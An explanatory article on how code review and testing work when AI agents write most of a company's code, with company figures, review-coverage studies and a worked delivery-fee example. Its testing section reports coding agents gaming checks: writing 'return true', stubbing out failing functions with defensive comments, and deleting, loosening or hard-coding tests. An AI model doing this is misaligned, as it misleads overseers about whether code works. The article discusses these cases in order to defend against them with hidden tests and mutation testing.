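# Review practices when AI agents write most of a company's production code

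## How code reaches production, and what "mostly written by AI" means

Code review means having someone other than the author examine a change to software before it becomes part of the product. The practice developed when people wrote all the code and writing it took longer than reading it. That changed with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and submit whole changes by themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. By 2026 several large companies were announcing that AI produced most of their new code, including code that goes into production, the live service that customers use, but their engineers had no more time to read it than before.

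The severity of that problem depends on what the checks between writing and release can do and on how much agent-written code passes through them. The announcements are a poor guide to that amount.

### One change, from edit to release

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but a customer who spends exactly €50 is charged for delivery and complains. The shop's software is text in thousands of files, which engineers collectively call the codebase. One line in one file checks whether the total is greater than 50 when it should check whether the total is at least 50, and fixing it takes one extra character.

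An engineer makes the repair in a private copy of the codebase. A version-control system, usually Git, stores every earlier state of the files and can show exactly which lines differ. The engineer also adds a nine-line test, a small program that runs the delivery rule on an order of exactly €50 and reports an error if delivery isn't free. The engineer then submits the edit for review as one unit, called a change, with a short description. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

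Submitting a change triggers continuous integration, in which servers automatically build the program with each proposed change and run all of the company's tests. If a test fails, the change goes back to its author. The tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and until now nobody at the shop had thought to test a total of exactly 50.

A colleague then reads the change, with the old and new lines side by side. The colleague might ask whether the mobile app has the same bug, or whether the rule should apply before or after a discount. The author answers the questions or corrects the code, and the colleague approves the change. Many companies set their systems to block unapproved changes.

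After approval, the engineer merges the change, adding it to the shared codebase from which the company builds the product. Meta calls this "landing." Customers still see the old rule until the company releases the new version, which is a separate step. In a staged release, the company first gives the new version to a small share of users or servers, perhaps 1%, and then to more if nothing goes wrong. Meanwhile, monitoring software tracks errors, response times and completed orders, and alerts an on-call engineer when a number leaves its usual range.

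If the new version causes problems, that engineer can halt the release or merge a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. A revert restores only the code, so if the faulty version charged 400 customers twice, somebody still has to find and refund them. A failure serious enough for the company to record and investigate is called a production incident.

Review is the only step on the way to production that needs a person to read code. Machines run the tests and monitor the released version, so a company can add capacity for those steps by renting more machines.

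### What review was for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied what Microsoft got from code review before AI agents wrote code. They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and sorted several hundred review comments by subject. People most often said they reviewed code to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, and most of those were small, local logic errors. Comments proposing improvements to working code, such as making it clearer, were about twice as common as comments about defects. The hardest task for reviewers was understanding the change.

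Much of the benefit of code review at Microsoft came from people learning parts of the codebase they had not written and keeping track of their team's work. Google adopted review early on for a related reason, to make engineers write code that others could understand, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), which drew on interviews, a survey and the records of about nine million reviewed changes at the company. The paper also describes a security purpose. When every change needs another person's approval, no employee can slip arbitrary code into the product alone. The approver also shares responsibility for the change with its author.

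Review served to find faults, spread knowledge of the code and make a second person answerable for it, though it was probably worse at finding faults than its users believed. Agents affect each purpose differently. Faults still need finding, but spreading knowledge becomes harder. An author who had typed every line used to understand the change before anyone reviewed it, and the reviewer then became the second person who did. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, and if that reviewer skims, the company runs code that none of its staff has read carefully.

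A company can also lose the second person's review without anyone breaking a rule. If it treats the engineer who instructed the agent as the author, a colleague must approve the change. But if it treats that engineer as the reviewer of the agent's work, only one person handles the change, where two did before.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in an interview that appeared in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) that an engineer should review every line of code, including code written by agents. About three months later, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026), he wrote that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. The median developer in the Google study submitted about three changes a week. Cherny is an extreme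 case, and he runs the product he was describing, but his two statements together suggest how difficult it is to review every line when agents produce this much code.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic has published the most carefully defined figure. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (covered in Fortune, 2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The essay also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

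According to a footnote, the count covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining 20% includes files that other software generated automatically, so people typed less than that. According to the same footnote, the figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders had given in public was higher because it included scripts and experimental code that never reach the product.

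The 90% figure goes back to March 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed the claim a little over seven months after the prediction. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away, but few people hearing the claim would take it that way.

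The estimate of 50% rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot check it. The objection was still sound, and in a later footnote Anthropic drew the same distinction between merged code and everything else. Redwood Research had also asked for an official number with a precise account of what it included. Meanwhile, people at Anthropic kept giving different answers. In the October 2025 NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, Cherny said that Claude Code wrote most of the code. He declined to name a percentage because the company was still working out how to measure it. By January 2026 he put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson gave Nolan a range of 70% to 90%.

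Google's number is simpler but much less well defined. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) compares this with a quarter in October 2024 and half in late 2025. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reported that Pichai described the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". That phrase would apply whether an engineer studied the code for an hour or only glanced at it.

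The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much of the work people still do. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published six months after Pichai's announcement, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some parts of that work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Both findings are compatible with AI writing most of the code, because the 75% figure measures only who produced the text. An engineer who redirects an agent halfway through a change contributes to it without typing any code.

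OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put AI's share of the company's code at roughly 80% in the spring of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) noted that this could mean two very different things. AI might write 80% of the lines that engineers commit (save to the codebase's history), or it might play some part, even as autocomplete, in 80% of the coding work. Brockman also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which fits the second meaning better.

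OpenAI's publications do not establish what share of its code AI writes. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's detailed September account of how its researchers use agents, gives no such figure. It describes the volume of code as easy to gather but hard to interpret, and instead reports how often agents succeed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. In a separate account of agents at work, OpenAI stated that its average engineer gets 99% of output tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces, from Codex. This figure is not a share of code, because it compares Codex with ChatGPT and does not count lines that people typed.

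### Why the percentages do not compare

The table sets each headline figure beside the thing it counts.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | more than 80% | lines merged to production and attributable to Claude | Anthropic |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | "new code", unit unspecified | Kanchwala |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | about 80% | "code", unit unspecified | The Next Web |
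| Snap, April 2026 | at least 65% | "new code", unit unspecified | Jacobs |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20% to 30% | code in some projects | Jacobs |
| Meta, target for late 2025 | 55% | agent-assisted changes in certain groups | Jacobs |
| Meta, target for early 2026 | 65% | engineers on some teams who use AI to write over 75% of the code they commit | Jacobs |

The share of code written by AI depends on what a company counts, even when the work and the reviewer's job are the same. Suppose that in the shop's repair, the engineer typed the corrected line and an agent wrote the nine lines of test. Counted by lines, AI wrote 90% of the change. A company that counts agent-assisted changes would score it as 100%, and one that counts only changes written entirely by an agent would score it as zero. A company that leaves tests out would also score it as zero.

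AI's measured share of code also depends on the stage at which it is counted. Older AI tools proposed the next few words or lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. In 2024, Google's researchers measured this kind of help by dividing the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number they accepted or typed by hand. AI's share was about half on this measure, while Google's executives put its share of new code at a quarter that same year. Merged lines are the better measure for judging review because they have at least passed the tests and received somebody's approval, whereas a programmer may delete or rewrite an accepted suggestion within minutes.

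Some reports also drop the qualifiers on these figures. Jacobs reported Satya Nadella's figure of 20% to 30% as applying to some of Microsoft's projects, but Nolan reported it as about 30% of the company's code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) said Meta was targeting levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year, but Meta's target is a share of engineers. If everyone on a team commits the same amount of code, the team can meet that target with AI writing just under half of the code, since 65% of 75% is about 49%.

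The companies also have reasons to prefer high figures for AI-written code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell coding agents, and Anthropic published its figures while it was preparing to go public. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, according to Jacobs. A target like Meta's gives engineers a reason to use an agent whether or not it helps. The Next Web cites the machine-learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that firms produce such numbers to hit adoption targets and that no outsider can audit them. Researchers with no such targets to meet have measured AI use in public code. Nolan describes a January 2026 study in *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub to AI. The study covers only one programming language and provides little evidence about private codebases.

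Even a well-defined share of AI-written code doesn't show whether people are writing less code themselves. Suppose a typical Anthropic engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them human-written. At eight times that output, the engineer would now produce 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 remain, which is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, and because some of the 160 lines are in automatically generated files or were written by Claude but missed by the count. Still, the share could have risen to 80% without anyone writing less, if agents added a great deal of code on top of what people were already writing.

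Some of the added code is plainly useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But some is surely filler. Redwood Research argued that AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort, which raises the AI share while adding little to real output. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that their own figure, an eightfold rise, is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, and the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

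This caveat matters less for review than for productivity, because a reviewer has to read a line before knowing whether it is worthless. Anthropic's figure is per engineer, so if the engineers split the reading evenly, each would have about eight times as many lines to read as in 2024. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

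## Measuring how much code people still read

Anthropic's eightfold rise doesn't show how much of the added code people read. A company can learn much of this from records it already has, because a code host such as GitHub stores who commented on each change, who approved it and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed count from 28 months of such records at one software company. By the end of that period, people there were leaving written comments on about a fifth of changes, roughly half the earlier share.

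### What to count

The simplest measure of load is changes per reviewer, which is the number of changes submitted in a month divided by the number of people who reviewed at least one. This average can mislead because some people review far more than others. At the company in the study, a few very busy reviewers raised the mean, so the researchers relied on the median reviewer instead. A company should look at both the mean and the median, because the busiest reviewers probably have the least time for each change.

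A count of changes is also easy to distort. If managers set a target for it, engineers can split the same work into smaller changes, which raises the count without adding anything to read. Measuring lines per change guards against that and shows when agents are submitting larger changes than people used to. Generated files and code copied from other projects can inflate this number. He et al. capped the size of the largest 1% of changes before adding up lines, because a few of them would otherwise have dominated the totals.

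Human review coverage is the share of changes that at least one person other than the author has reviewed. Measuring it requires excluding reviews by bots first. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records at this company and about half of the comments, so a count that included them would not have shown how many changes people reviewed. Some bots post from ordinary user accounts and have to be identified manually.

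Coverage includes reviews of very different depth. A substantive review has at least one written comment from a person, and a silent approval has none. You can't tell from these labels how carefully someone read a single change. A colleague at the online shop who works carefully through the delivery repair, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" is recorded as giving a silent approval, while one who types "looks good" without opening the file is recorded as giving a substantive review. A shift from comments to silence over thousands of changes is still worth knowing about, whether reviewers stopped commenting out of trust or for lack of time.

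A company should split waiting time into the wait until a person first responds and the time from that response until the change merges. Counting an AI reviewer's near-instant reply would make the first wait look like seconds, so that wait should end only when a person other than the author responds. The study below shows why a company should also report waiting time separately for changes that received a substantive review.

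These counts are more useful if they begin before the company changes its process. Most of the history stays on the code host and can be counted later, but it is hard to reconstruct who or what wrote each change. The company in the study had a label for changes created by AI, but the researchers could not observe the rules that employees or tools followed in applying it. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, 36 had submitted at least one change with that label.

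### One company's records

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

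It reached the target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of changes carried the AI label, up from almost none. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
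| Changes with a substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that people reviewed fell even though they reviewed more changes, because the total grew faster. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting percentages apply to early 2025, the number of changes with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with any human review rose from 89 to about 211. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

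Most of the extra human effort went into silent approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the target, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Three commented reviews a month may be close to what a typical engineer there would do alongside other work, though the study did not test whether time was the constraint.

The study's review figures are weaker evidence about cause than its main result, which concerned output. He and colleagues estimated the effect on output with a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's monthly code changes rose or fell after that person first used AI, and compared this with the same months for colleagues whose AI use had not changed, which removes trends that affect everybody. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of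 use reached in April 2026, well short of the raw doubling. For review, the paper reports only a single company-wide series and no causal estimate. Policy also caused part of the fall in coverage, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The choice of company also limits how far the result generalizes. The company had unlimited tool budgets, many new codebases and a public target, and the researchers treat its gains in output as an upper bound for the industry. Its review practices may be unusual for the same reasons. A company whose code volume rose less would have had less need to bypass human reviewers.

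### How much more each reviewer had to read

The number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew about 1.7-fold, from 35 lines to 61. Together, these increases suggest roughly 3.5 times as many lines per reviewer.

That figure is only approximate, because multiplying the median size of a change by the number of changes doesn't usually give the total. The median is the size of the middle change, so it doesn't reflect how large the biggest ones are. For example, three changes of 10, 35 and 900 lines have a median of 35 and a total of 945. If the middle one grows to 61 lines, the median rises by 74% but the total rises by less than 3%.

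The study's averages give a better estimate of the total amount of reading. In the same table, lines changed per developer per month rose from 5,246 to 12,505, and changes per developer rose from 21.2 to 43.4. The mean change therefore grew by 16%, from about 247 lines to about 288. Combined with the growth in changes and reviewers, this gives about 2.4 times as many lines per reviewer. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of very large changes contains most of the lines. Those large changes grew proportionally less than the typical change did. The median is the better measure of the size of an ordinary change.

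Both estimates count lines submitted per reviewer, including lines in the third of changes that no person reviewed. If those changes are excluded, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many changes as before. The load doubled, but reviewers' work rose by less because the company moved the difference to machines.

### Faster on average, slower where people comment

He and colleagues tracked the overall time from a change's first saved edit to its merge at the company. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten changes were merged, peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. A manager who watched only this number would have concluded that the review problem was over.

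Among changes with a substantive review, the same measure started at about 63 hours, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes received a substantive review and the rest merged quickly.

The researchers also compared changes labelled as agent-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target, the agent-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after a first human response. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, and people were about as likely to review them as other changes. This is a correlation, since the label may go to different kinds of work, but it suggests that reviewers weren't singling out agent-written changes for lighter review. Review coverage fell for changes in general as their number grew.

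### Why flat reverts don't show that quality held

The share of the company's changes that were reverts stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, as human review decreased. This is the most reassuring result in the study. If reviewers had been catching many serious faults, and agents were making as many as people had, less review should have led to more reverts. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say it cannot rule out some harm from the reduced review.

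One reason to interpret the revert rate cautiously is that the number of changes has also grown. If the same share of changes is reverted but there are three times as many changes, there will be about three times as many reverts. The study estimates that, per developer, reverts grew by a factor of 1.4 while all changes grew by a factor of 1.8. Customers are affected by the number of failures in a week, which can rise even when the failure rate per change falls.

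The measure also counts reverts without linking each one to the change it undid, so it can't show whether engineers reverted agent-written changes more often than others. It misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole that can sit undetected in a product for years. The months with the least human review came at the end of the data, so faults introduced then had the least time to surface.

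Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall, but the records don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. The researchers checked whether people who submitted an agent-written change were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same codebase within a week. They were, by about five percentage points, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly as much, so they were busier in general. The test would miss a repair made by a colleague or more than a week later, and it didn't check whether the fix touched the same files.

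The study had no data on production incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain. To find out whether quality had declined, a company would need to trace each incident to the change that caused it, then compare incident rates for changes that had a substantive review, a silent approval or no human review. It would also have to account for people tending to review the riskiest changes most closely.

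### Heavier review at 655 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) found a different pattern in a much larger sample. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, they could compare early adopters with later ones, before and after adoption. The comparison is valid if, without the agents, both groups would have followed the same course. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delay purchases by different amounts at different firms, for reasons unrelated to how fast each firm is growing.

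The August version covered 718 firms and found that agents raised the number of changes by 23% and lines of code by 30%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November revision, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers up to August 2026. In that version, changes rose by 35.7%, lines of code by 44%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%.

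The estimates have changed with revisions to the sample and a longer study period, but their direction has stayed the same. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reported a 49% rise in review time, a figure from an earlier version of the estimates.

Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued two days before his summary that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without examining it closely enough to find a serious fault. He withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper. In that paper, labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% after adoption, while labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, the average firm was spending about as much review labour on each line as before. At the company with the doubling target, however, lines per reviewer more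 than doubled.

Both studies found that agent-written work brought more comments and slower review. They differ most in how much the number of changes grew, which was by about a third at the average Jellyfish firm and threefold at the single company. This could explain their different results. Firms may be able to keep reviewing carefully through a moderate rise by shifting people's time to review, but start to bypass people when the rise is larger. The evidence for bypassing people after a larger rise comes from only one company.

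The average number of comments per change can also rise while reviewers comment on fewer changes. Suppose ten changes used to get one comment each, and now two get eight comments each and the other eight get none. The average has risen from 1 to 1.6, but the share of changes with any comments has fallen from 100% to 20%. Comments per change therefore can't replace a count of the changes that nobody commented on.

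Woodruff argues that slower review means the safeguard is working. Completed work items, the closest measure to finished software, rose by 13.7%, less than the number of changes did, and he attributes the gap to reviewers catching problems and sending code back. The extra comments and revisions support him. But the wait before a reviewer began also grew by 59.9%, and no problems are caught during that wait. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This is encouraging, but many of the objections to flat reverts apply here too. The paper has no incident data. Firms that pay to measure their engineers' work may also be better organised than most.

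Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the queue quickly. In the November data, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, and newcomers need time to learn it. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. The paper's model suggests that the pressure to change that could become strong. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Time to approval falls whether a firm helps people review faster or removes them from review, and it fell at the company with the doubling target.

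### Who comments on agents' changes in open source

Outsiders can see individual changes in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Of these changes, 20,621 had no recorded review and 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human review. People visibly took part in reviewing the other 5,350 and were the only reviewers of 1,316 of them.

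The 84% figure may include changes that someone read and approved silently, because the researchers could not tell a silent approval from no review and counted every change without comments as unreviewed. The remaining 16% is therefore comparable to the software company's substantive share of about 21%, not to its 68% coverage. Even 16% is a generous measure of scrutiny. Of the 11,118 human comments, 3,154 were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 789 were commands to other automated tools. The other 7,175 included both real criticism of the code and remarks such as "thanks".

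The headline figure also depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in 2,896 of 9,616 agent-written changes (30%) and 1,718 of 5,574 human-written ones (31%). In the rest of the sample, which had no human-written changes, the share for agent-written changes was about 10%. Low human participation seems to be largely a feature of those projects, some of which may have a single maintainer who runs the agent and merges its work. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of changes.

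In the shared projects, human reviewers' behavior varied more with whether a person or an agent wrote the change. People were the only reviewers of 920 human-written changes but only 552 agent-written ones, although the agent-written group was much larger. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's changes. A company that counts written comments as evidence of review should separate instructions from criticism, because someone who writes "Fix the failing test" may have read only the test report.

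AI review has spread well beyond the companies in these studies. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's report that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform. GitHub sells one of these agents, but it also has the platform's records. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewed about 84% of changes, but this figure isn't directly comparable with GitHub's, which counts reviews rather than changes.

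### What engineers report

Logs don't show whether a reviewer understood the code. Researchers can ask reviewers in surveys, though the answers are less reliable than logs. The LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026 surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed every part. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the report, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits if companies believe they are short of reviewers.

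*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said changes submitted per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. That fits the average increase of 35.7% in Chen and Stratton's data, which gives some reason to trust the respondents' answers about volume despite the survey's sponsor.

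The survey also found that 47% of respondents' organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These are self-assessments, so a company that wants a more reliable answer could pick a few merged changes each month and ask the person who approved each one to explain what it does.

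## Testing code when the agent also writes the tests

Companies whose engineers can't read every change rely more on tests, which can run automatically on each one. But coding agents now write many of those tests too. A passing test is evidence that code is right only if wrong code would have failed it, and wrong code is less likely to fail a test that the same agent wrote.

### What a passing test shows

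Suppose the online shop asks an agent to write its delivery rule from scratch. Delivery costs €4.90 and is free on orders of €50 or more. The agent writes a function, a named piece of code that takes in one value and returns another:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The agent also writes two tests, which check that an order of €20 is charged €4.90 and an order of €80 is charged nothing. Both pass, which shows that the function is correct for those two totals. Concluding that it is correct for every total means assuming that €20 represents all small orders and €80 all large ones. That assumption is weakest near €50, where a programmer is most likely to make a mistake.

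Test coverage, a common measure, wouldn't expose the gap, because it measures how much of the code runs during the tests, not whether any test would fail if the result were wrong. These two tests run every line, so the shop's tools would report 100% coverage.

The agent might also misread the request. If it takes "€50 or more" to mean "more than €50", it will write the wrong comparison and then a test confirming that an order of exactly €50 is charged €4.90. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. When two people write the code and the test separately, this happens only if both make the same mistake. Having a second agent write the test from the original request alone gives some of that protection, though it may misread the same ambiguous sentence.

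An agent can also make the tests pass without solving the problem. It can delete a failing test, skip it, or loosen it until any answer passes. It can also hard-code results for the tested inputs, for example by writing a function that returns €4.90 for 20, zero for 80 and wrong values for every other input.

Engineers have seen agents take shortcuts like these in real projects. McCarthy (2026), chief technology officer of StrongDM, whose software controls who can log in to a company's systems, recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that his team's agent passed narrow tests by writing "return true", which reports success whatever the input. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, describes asking agents to fix the errors that kept a large body of new code from compiling into a runnable program.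 The agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending the workarounds. Sumner told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours. Neither McCarthy nor Sumner reports how often agents took these shortcuts.

### Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches faults. A tool makes a copy of the code, plants one small fault in it and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have caught the fault. If they all pass, the tool reports that the tests missed it. The tool then restores the code and tries another fault. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch.

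The table shows five faults that a tool might plant in the delivery function. The second column shows the results with only the agent's two tests. The third adds a test for an order of exactly €50, and the last adds another for €49.99.

| Planted fault | €20 and €80 | Adding €50.00 | Adding €49.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | missed | caught | caught |
| 50 becomes 51 | missed | caught | caught |
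| 50 becomes 49 | missed | missed | caught |
| €4.90 becomes zero | caught | caught | caught |
| The two results change places | caught | caught | caught |
| Mutation score | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The first fault in the table overcharged the shop's customer. The agent's tests had full coverage but would still have passed with this fault in the code.

Running the tests once for every planted fault is slow. With 1,000 planted faults and a ten-minute test run, it would occupy one machine for nearly seven days, so a company may limit the exercise to the lines that a change touches and the tests that run those lines. Some planted faults are also harmless. For amounts in whole cents, "at least 5,000" and "more than 4,999" are the same rule, so no test can distinguish them. Somebody has to identify these cases, or the score will be worse than it should be.

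A high mutation score also doesn't show that the code does what the company wanted. If the agent misread the rule, it might write "more than 50" in the code and test totals of €50.00 and €50.01 against the same misreading. The tests would catch all five kinds of fault, but customers who spent exactly €50 would still pay for delivery. An agent told to raise the score can do so by writing tests that use the code's current output as the expected answer. Mutation testing therefore works best on tests whose expected answers come from a source other than the code.

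### Tests that the agent cannot see or edit

A person can supply independent answers before the agent starts. For the delivery rule, that means four totals and four fees, which the manager who set the policy could check in a few seconds without reading any code. The company stores these examples where the agent can read but not edit them.

The coding agent can still special-case the examples it sees, so a company can also keep some tests hidden. A person, or a separate agent working only from the written requirement, prepares these tests and stores them outside the codebase. After the coding agent finishes its work using the visible tests, continuous integration runs the hidden ones on a machine the agent can't reach. If a change passes all the visible tests but fails many hidden ones, the agent has probably fitted its code to the examples. A company can track the gap between the two pass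 rates over time and use it to compare agents.

Hidden tests become less effective with use because each failure report sent to the agent reveals something about what they check. After enough attempts, the agent can fit its code to these tests too. Reporting only that a test failed slows this down but makes genuine mistakes harder to fix. The tests also need updating when requirements change, because a test that still uses last year's delivery threshold will reject correct code.

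A company can have its systems flag any change that edits both a function and an existing test of that function, or that reduces the number of checks that run. Locking every test isn't practical, because many legitimate changes alter what the software should do, and the tests then have to change too. If a reviewer has only ten minutes for a large change, reading the edited tests is a good use of that time.

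### Rules in place of examples

In property-based testing, an engineer writes a statement that should be true of every input, instead of testing single examples. A tool then generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that makes the statement false. When it finds one, it usually simplifies the input to the smallest case that still fails, so the engineer has a readable starting point.

The shop might require that the order in which a customer adds items to the basket never changes the delivery fee. Many programming languages store decimal numbers approximately, so adding the same prices in a different order can produce slightly different totals, and near €50 that difference could change whether the customer pays for delivery. The rule looks too obvious to test, and an engineer writing examples by hand would be unlikely to think of this case. It is also much harder for the agent to special-case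 the tests, because it doesn't know which inputs the tool will generate.

A property can expose a fault only if the fault violates it. "Adding an item never raises the delivery fee" is true whether the threshold is "at least 50" or "more than 50", so it would never expose that fault. Random inputs can also miss the few values that would reveal a fault. If a tool picks 100 totals uniformly at random between €0 and €200, the chance that at least one is exactly €50.00 is about 0.5%. For this function, a person who thinks to test a total of €50.00 does better than a tool that generates random inputs.

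Fuzzing is a related technique that mainly tests whether a program crashes on strange input. Sumner's team runs it around the clock on the parts of Bun that read files. By July 2026, the fuzzer had run that code about 100 billion times, leading to around 15 changes that fixed bugs. An agent writes each fix, and people review it.

A compiler can enforce some rules without running the program. A type is a label for a kind of value, such as an amount in cents, and a compiler can refuse to build a program that adds an amount in cents to a percentage. It applies the rule to every line, whoever wrote it. Storing money as whole cents would also remove the shop's rounding problem. Sumner chose Rust for Bun because its compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that his team had been fixing one at a time in Zig, the old language. The protection is incomplete, because about 4% of Bun's new code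 is in blocks that turn off some of those checks.

Architecture rules control which parts of a program may depend on which others. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI in which agents wrote all the code. Lopopolo's team divided each area of the product into fixed layers, from basic data types up to the screens that users see, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. Automatic checks enforce this, along with file size limits and naming rules, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on fixing the problem. The checks help keep code orderly, which is part of a reviewer's job, but they would not catch a function with the wrong delivery threshold.

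### Proof for every input

Formal verification goes further than testing because it covers every possible input. An engineer states exactly what the code must do, and a mathematical proof shows that the code always does it. For the shop, the statement might be that for every total in whole cents, the fee is 0 if the total is at least 5,000 and 490 otherwise. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof and rejects it if any step is faulty, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

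The statement itself has no such protection. If an agent writes it and mistakenly puts "more than 5,000", the proof will guarantee that the code follows the wrong rule. A person should therefore read the statement even if nobody reads the code or the proof. This is quick for a delivery fee, but an exact description of what a whole shop should do could be long and difficult to get right.

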